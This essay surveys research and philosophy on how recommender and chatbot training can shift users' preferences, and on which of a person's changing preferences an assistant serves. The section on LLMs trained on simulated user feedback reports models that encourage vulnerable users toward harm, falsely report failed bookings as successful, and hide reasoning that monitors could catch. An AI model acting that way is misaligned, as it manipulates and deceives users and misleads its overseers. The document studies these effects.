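A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Some changes, such as teaching a person a complex idea or gradually shifting their tastes, take many steps, and a system cannot learn a ten-step plan if training considers only five. A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to repay its initial cost. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this second effect precise for finite, deterministic DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is permanent. Training on current preferences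 creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon if

best average reward per step after the change > best average reward per step without it

where both averages are taken over an unlimited future. The proof constructs a policy that brings about the change as soon as possible and then collects the higher reward. Reaching the change takes a limited number of steps, so its cost is limited too, while the advantage grows with every later step. If the change costs 1,000 points and then gains half a point per step, for example, it pays after 2,000 steps. There are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, so beyond some horizon none that leaves the person unchanged can be best. The advantage per step can be as small as one likes, and the person's initial objection, however strong, only delays the point at which influence pays.

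The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon also takes delayed losses into account. Clickbait earns extra clicks now but makes users lose trust. Suppose a trusting user yields a reward of 2 for an honest headline and 3 for clickbait, but after seeing clickbait becomes disillusioned and yields only 1 per headline. A system that maximizes reward over one step shows clickbait immediately. Over two steps, starting with clickbait yields 3 + 1 = 4, while showing an honest headline first and clickbait second yields 2 + 3 = 5, so a system that maximizes reward over two steps starts with the honest headline. If it replans at every step, it postpones the clickbait each time and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

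As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthened the horizon to discourage clickbait might also make it worthwhile for the system to foster addiction, which takes longer to establish.

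It can also be hard to determine how far ahead a system plans. For example, a recommender might predict, for each video, how long the user will keep watching during the whole session, and then show the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time, but the length of the session depends on what it recommends later, so its predictions include the effects of its future choices. Each time developers retrain it on data from its latest version, its predictions improve, which improves its choices and provides better data for the next round. This cycle is a standard way to find the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that with sufficiently accurate predictions, the recommender would eventually behave like a system that plans over the whole session. In practice, prediction errors and changes in the audience may prevent this.

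### Short-sighted learners in tests

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted learners ignore the future. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent. In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracted half a point from the present round's reward and added one point to the next round's. Always cooperating averaged 0 per round, and always defecting averaged −0.5. The agents were trained only on the present round's reward, so they should always have defected, and with a basic learning method they almost always did.

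The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They kept the reward and the basic learning method the same. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because learners that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it when the selection took place. A similar effect appeared without a population under Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation then looks about as good as defection, even to a learner that gives the future no weight.

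Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Each time the recommender put an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic grew, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender's task was only to predict clicks. The team built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment tested whether the training method would increase them. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, and also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

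Better predictions alone might have caused some of this, so the team compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in readers above 60% accuracy, but smaller changes below it. This fits the idea that only fairly capable learners find such strategies, though the evidence comes from a single toy environment. As a remedy, the team rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma test but did not work well on the simulated news site.

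### Simulated recommender users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders on simulated users. Each user's preferences were represented as a point on a circle, and all users started near the same point. At each step, a user chose an item from a list, and their preferences then drifted towards ones that the expected supply of items would satisfy more easily. Users whose preferences lay in certain parts of the circle away from the starting point chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

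The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. They also trained versions of the recommender whose objective included the last two scores, to penalize moving users away from those preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
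|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users' preferences into one small region, far from where they began. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences the same way but less far. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to their initial preferences. This was expected because its training rewarded the same scores that the evaluation used. The more informative result is that engagement fell by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

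A real company cannot see its users' preferences or the rules by which they change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. The network overestimated the long-term recommender without the penalty, scoring it at 1.28 by users' initial preferences when the correct figure was −0.08, but still ranked it below the penalised one. A developer could therefore use such a network to choose between recommenders before release, but not to measure how much harm each would do.

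The method assumes a known formula for how users choose items given their preferences. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender optimizing over the long term would gain by shifting users' preferences, and they acknowledge that this may not be true in real settings. The results show that standard reinforcement learning can find and use such opportunities, but not how often they exist.

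### Language models trained on simulated user feedback

Chatbots can learn from users' ratings much as recommenders learn from clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model and retrained it on the ratings, using a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. The study used about 128,000 opening situations across four kinds of use, and conversations lasted one or two turns.

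Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, because they rated it well for supporting them. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user expressed. When a tool for booking travel failed, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

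Not all of this is influence on preferences. The political and therapy users already held the views that the model endorsed, and the travellers gave good ratings because they could not see the error. The fourth use comes closest to influencing preferences. Users were undecided about a risky step, such as trying smoking, and those who took it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it guarantees a good experience. In DR-MDP terms, the model moved users into a state in which they gave more reward, and it needed only a two-turn conversation to do so.

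Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others had descriptions implying that they were independent, and they rated it badly. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. The vulnerable users were easier to recognise in the simulation because the researchers had asked for descriptions that hinted at the trait. The clues in real conversations are less deliberate, but a company's chatbot would have far more conversations to learn from.

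Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

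The researchers also gave the trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate strategy. More often, the models justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded, although they had not reasoned this way during training. Monitors that check a model's reasoning for plans to manipulate could therefore miss manipulation described as kindness.

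Every user in these recommender and chatbot experiments was simulated, and the researchers chose how the users would respond. The GPT-4o episode left open whether a real system changes what people want. To find out, a developer would have to follow similar people with and without the system for long enough to separate its influence from changes in preference that would have happened anyway.

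## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

On Monday, Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. On Friday evening, she asks it for a burger. Suppose the assistant knows her preferences at all times perfectly. On Monday, she preferred by 8 points that it refuse an order like this one. On Friday evening, she prefers by 10 points that it place the order. On Saturday morning, she will prefer by 6 points that it had refused. The assistant still has to decide which of these preferences to serve, and so whether to order the burger.

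An assistant that always follows a person's latest preference can't help them keep a resolution, and one that always follows the earliest can't let them change their mind. Knowing more facts would sometimes help. If Alice learned on Wednesday that her diagnosis was wrong, her Monday self would probably agree to the burger, because the instruction depended on the diagnosis. But if she is simply hungry, this is the situation she gave the instruction for. Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of a person's reward functions and how they change, and still find no neat solution. They conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself, not from uncertainty about what people prefer.

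### Four more objectives

Existing training methods can reward unwanted influence on a person, whether they serve that person's initial, current or final preferences. Carroll and colleagues also examine four objectives meant to avoid this.

One serves the preferences the person would have had without the system. At each step, every cognitive state counts in proportion to how likely it would be if the system had always done nothing:

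total = sum over steps t and cognitive states θ of P(θ at step t under inaction) × R_θ(state, action, next state)

This objective lets people outgrow their initial preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, he would return to his ordinary views by the next step if the system did nothing. The objective therefore evaluates the first step by his preferences as a believer and the rest by his ordinary preferences, so the best policy shows him the theories once more and then stops. But the objective fails Derek, who without the system would go on wanting to be a poet and never become one. It evaluates the outcome by that lasting ambition, so the best policy turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although he hates the life. The objective also does not reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

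Another objective serves current preferences but forbids influencing them. The policy must leave every possible sequence of cognitive states as probable as it would be under inaction. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also stops the AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise. Alice's assistant could look for a cheaper restaurant if the price didn't affect her preferences, but it couldn't remind her why she wanted to eat well if the reminder would strengthen her resolve. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy this objective selects.

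A developer could instead prioritize one set of preferences, such as those Alice has when she is calm. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal judge for this purpose. Richard Brandt described one who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can reach such a state to give feedback, so a system would have to guess what the ideal judge would say.

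If the system is to privilege a state that people do reach, someone has to choose that state. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's. The two cases have the same rewards and transitions, so a rule that considers only those must treat them the same way and will get one of them wrong. Serving the chosen preferences can also lead the person to stop holding them, as with Derek.

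### When every possible self has a veto

The fourth objective allows influence only if no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function R_θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass this test, the objective selects any that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues call the combination ParetoUD.

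Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself, and often nothing else does. With his ordinary views, Bob values doing nothing at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If a system shows him the theories at k out of N steps, the total for his ordinary self is

10 × (N − k) − 100 × k = 10N − 110k

Unless k is zero, this is less than the 10N he would get from inaction. A single self that objects to every alternative rules them all out, however much the others would gain.

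Even selves that the system never creates have a veto. Suppose the system could show Bob a weather report, which is worth 12 to his ordinary self and does not change his views. As a believer, he would value doing nothing at −100 and the report at −110, because he would think the forecasters were part of the plot. Bob would never become a believer under a policy that showed him only weather reports, but the believer is still reachable because another policy could create him, so his objection rules out the report.

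The test compares totals, so it can also approve a policy that includes something one of a person's selves strongly objects to. Suppose the believer valued a weather report at −101 instead. The system could then show 99 weather reports and one conspiracy video. Compared with inaction, Bob's ordinary self would gain 198 from the reports and lose 110 from the video, while the believer would lose 99 from the reports and gain 200 from the video. Both would gain overall, so the policy would pass.

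For Alice, only inaction passes the test, however inaction is defined. If it means ignoring the order, her Monday self vetoes placing it, and if it means processing orders as usual, her Friday self vetoes refusing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice makes sense for a system whose purpose is to change people, but it is less helpful for an assistant that Alice already has.

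### Philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers have discussed the same conflict without reference to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when young but no longer does. Most people would say that the old desire gives this person no reason to write poems now, yet many of them think it rational to provide for desires they will have only in the future. Parfit asks what justifies counting future desires while ignoring past ones.

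Part of the answer is that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to go swimming this afternoon usually wants it only if they will still feel like it then. The young poet's ambition had no such condition, and neither did Alice's instruction, which she gave because she expected her desire to change. Parfit also distinguishes desires that rest on a value judgement from those that don't. Someone who comes to think the judgement was mistaken has a reason to disregard the old desire. On Friday, Alice may still think her health matters more than a burger. If so, she has not rejected the judgement behind Monday's instruction.

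Parfit describes a case that resembles Alice's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates, and he plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks that she could reasonably feel bound to the young man who received the promise, and that the older man cannot release her from it. The argument depends on how much the husband has changed, because Parfit holds that the psychological ties between earlier and later selves come in degrees. It supports Alice's Monday self much less, because only four days separate her from the woman asking for a burger.

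Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats such a decision as a problem of combining the values of different selves:

value of an option = sum over selves i of wᵢ × uᵢ(option)

where uᵢ is how much self i values the option and wᵢ is that self's weight. With equal weights for Monday, Friday and Saturday, refusing the burger beats ordering it by (8 − 10 + 6)/3, or about 1.3 points. If Friday's self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, ordering wins by 1.5. Pettigrew does not think that rationality dictates a single set of weights. He does argue that past selves can have a claim on someone who benefits from their sacrifices, which would favour Monday's Alice if she had spent the week dieting.

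The sum also requires the selves' values to be on the same scale, which reward learning does not ensure. If hunger made Alice choose more consistently, a Bradley–Terry model might assign Friday's preference a value of 15 instead of 10, even if the burger mattered no more to her. With equal weights, that would reverse the decision. Bob's case is harder because the system's choice determines whether the believer will exist to be included in the sum.

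L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether people can assign these values at all. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Paul compares them to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it and that you can't understand until you try. Their reports are good evidence that you would be satisfied afterwards, but your satisfaction would come from preferences that the change had created. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. An assistant could collect far more testimony than any one person could, but that testimony would have the same limitation. Even if a million satisfied believers showed that Bob would probably be satisfied too, his ordinary self could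 accept this and still refuse.

In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann treats a change in values as more legitimate when the person helps to direct it, and less legitimate when it works by weakening their ability to notice, resist or reverse it. This can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana has a large part in her change if she signed up for the trainer, knows what the nudges are for and can switch them off, whereas Bob has no part in his if a system converts him without telling him. The standard DR-MDP omits these facts because its reward functions evaluate actions and their results, but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about such changes directly.

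### One fixed function over whole histories

A defender of the static-preference assumption can use that suggestion as a reply. Alice's taste in food changes, but she may have a settled view about which changes should count. She might want the assistant to act on a new preference only if she formed it calmly and at least a day before ordering. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called preferences about one's own desires second-order desires. If Alice's second-order desires stay fixed, the assistant still has a fixed target.

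A proof by Carroll and colleagues supports this reply. Let U be any rule that assigns a value to a complete history, including every action and cognitive state. They prove that some ordinary MDP with one unchanging reward function has the same best policies as U. Its state at each step is the whole history so far, and its reward is zero until the final step, when it equals U for the completed history. A policy's expected reward is then its expected value under U, so the two problems rank all policies identically.

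For Alice, U could be 1 if the assistant follows her rule about calm changes of mind throughout, and 0 otherwise. This function never changes, but the best action under it on Friday depends on what she said on Wednesday. So a fixed function can represent changing preferences. A defender of fixed functions can add that the remaining problem is the familiar one of learning the right function.

The reply's weakness is that the proof takes U as given and doesn't show how to choose it. The same construction works if U assigns 1 to every history in which Bob ends up believing conspiracy theories. Someone still has to decide whether Alice's function should favour Monday's preferences, Friday's or some combination, which was the original question.

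Second-order desires can settle which preferences to serve if they are stable. If Alice endorses her rule on Monday, Friday and Saturday, the assistant should refuse the burger, and the static view describes her well. But on Friday she may reject the rule itself and say that she never wants a machine to overrule her again. A third-order desire about which rules should count doesn't solve the problem, because that desire can change too.

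Learning such a function would also be difficult. If Alice is in one of two states of mind each day and the assistant takes one of two actions, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories in a 30-day month. Comparisons between single answers give almost no information about how she would rank those histories. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true function of this kind, and expect that developers could not recover it even if it existed. For a narrow matter such as food orders, however, Alice could state her rule, and a developer could check periodically whether she still agreed with it.

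### Standards for a role

People often help friends with changing preferences without first settling which of those preferences to serve. This gives Carroll and colleagues some hope that AI assistants could acceptably do the same. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that developers align a system with standards suited to its social role instead of with anyone's preferences. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

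The proposal rests on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is not the most basic fact about what matters to someone. Values can also be incommensurable, meaning a person may have no exchange rate between them. Alice may care about both her health and her freedom to choose without being able to say how many points each is worth, but a reward function has to assign points to both.

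Under role-based standards, the right response to the same burger request could depend on the assistant's role. A general assistant might remind Alice of Monday's instruction, ask whether she wants to set it aside, and then do as she says. A programme she joined to control her eating might hold her to the instruction until the next day. Her choice of service would be evidence of how firmly she wanted to bind herself. Agreeing on a standard in advance also reduces an assistant's incentive to put Alice in a more agreeable mood, since her mood doesn't change the standard.

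But people disagree about standards too, and they have had little time to develop standards for a system that advises millions of people for years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement among the people affected over adding up their preferences, but present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Developers would also need a way to train a system to meet the agreed standard. If they used a reward model that scored how closely each answer resembled a good assistant's, the system could learn to only appear to assist well, as with any other proxy reward.

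### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is unavoidable, and they criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their proposal, *Constructive Alignment*, has a system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to conditions on how the person changes. The system should not worsen conflicts between layers of preference, such as Alice's craving for a burger and her commitment to her health. Looking back at the end, she should endorse the course of events. The system should also limit how far it moves her preferences, avoid making the beliefs behind them less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants.

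The conditions need one another. An assistant that soothes Alice's health worries until she happily eats fast food would pass the test of looking back, because she ends up satisfied. If it soothed her with falsehoods, it would fail the condition on beliefs. If it used only true but carefully selected facts, it might pass that condition too, and the limit on influence would have to stop it. For that limit, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's average preferences under the system's policy with their average preferences under a baseline policy:

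sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B, and each gap ≤ δ

The gap at each step is the distance between the two averages. Designers choose B and δ. Suppose soothing lowers Alice's preference for healthy food by another half a point each week compared with the baseline. The gaps over four weeks are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the limit B were 4, the total would exceed it in the fourth week.

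This formula has unintended effects. It counts a lasting change again at every step, so a single shift of 0.1 lasting a year of weekly steps would use up 5.2 points and also exceed the limit. It can also miss large changes, because it compares averages. If a news feed were equally likely to move a reader three points to the left or three points to the right, the average would stay the same and the gap would be zero. The stricter constraint from Carroll and colleagues would detect this, since it compares the probabilities of every course the reader's preferences could take.

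The baseline matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran allow it to vary with the setting. Designers of an educational system, for example, might compare it with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits people badly when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also leave open the limits and the distance measure, which they describe as partly normative choices. The framework is a sketch without experiments, but it requires designers to state how much influence they consider acceptable, which a single reward function does not.

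### Instructions as evidence

OpenAI takes a more practical approach in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec also tells models how to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone intends, and asks them to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

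OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers someone who wants to send an angry email they might regret on reflection. The model can point this out and help the person think, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The model therefore should not simply act on the preferences of an imagined, wiser self. The passage also warns against optimising for immediate approval, which would serve whatever mood the person was in.

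This approach suggests reminding Alice of Monday's instruction and then letting her decide. It would prevent the assistant from refusing the burger only because it predicts that she will regret it on Saturday. But Monday's instruction differs from a prediction because Alice made that decision herself, about this kind of request. Her Monday instruction and her Friday request are both clear, so clarity alone can't determine which one to follow. Letting her decide on Friday protects her from an overbearing assistant, but it makes the assistant much less useful for keeping resolutions.

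Helping someone reflect also influences them. An assistant that reminds Alice of the diagnosis will probably get a different answer from one that reminds her how hard she has worked this week, even if both reminders are true. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, either reminder counts as influence if it changes how her preferences develop. Developers therefore still need a standard for which considerations an assistant should raise. Part of that standard could be the person's ability to notice and resist the influence, which Ammann emphasizes.

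Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers that give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since a short pause does little harm and the sender can still send it. A written specification also only describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and training may produce something else. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If developers trained an assistant on Friday evening's ratings, it could learn to remind Alice of Monday's instruction in whatever way made her most comfortable ignoring it.
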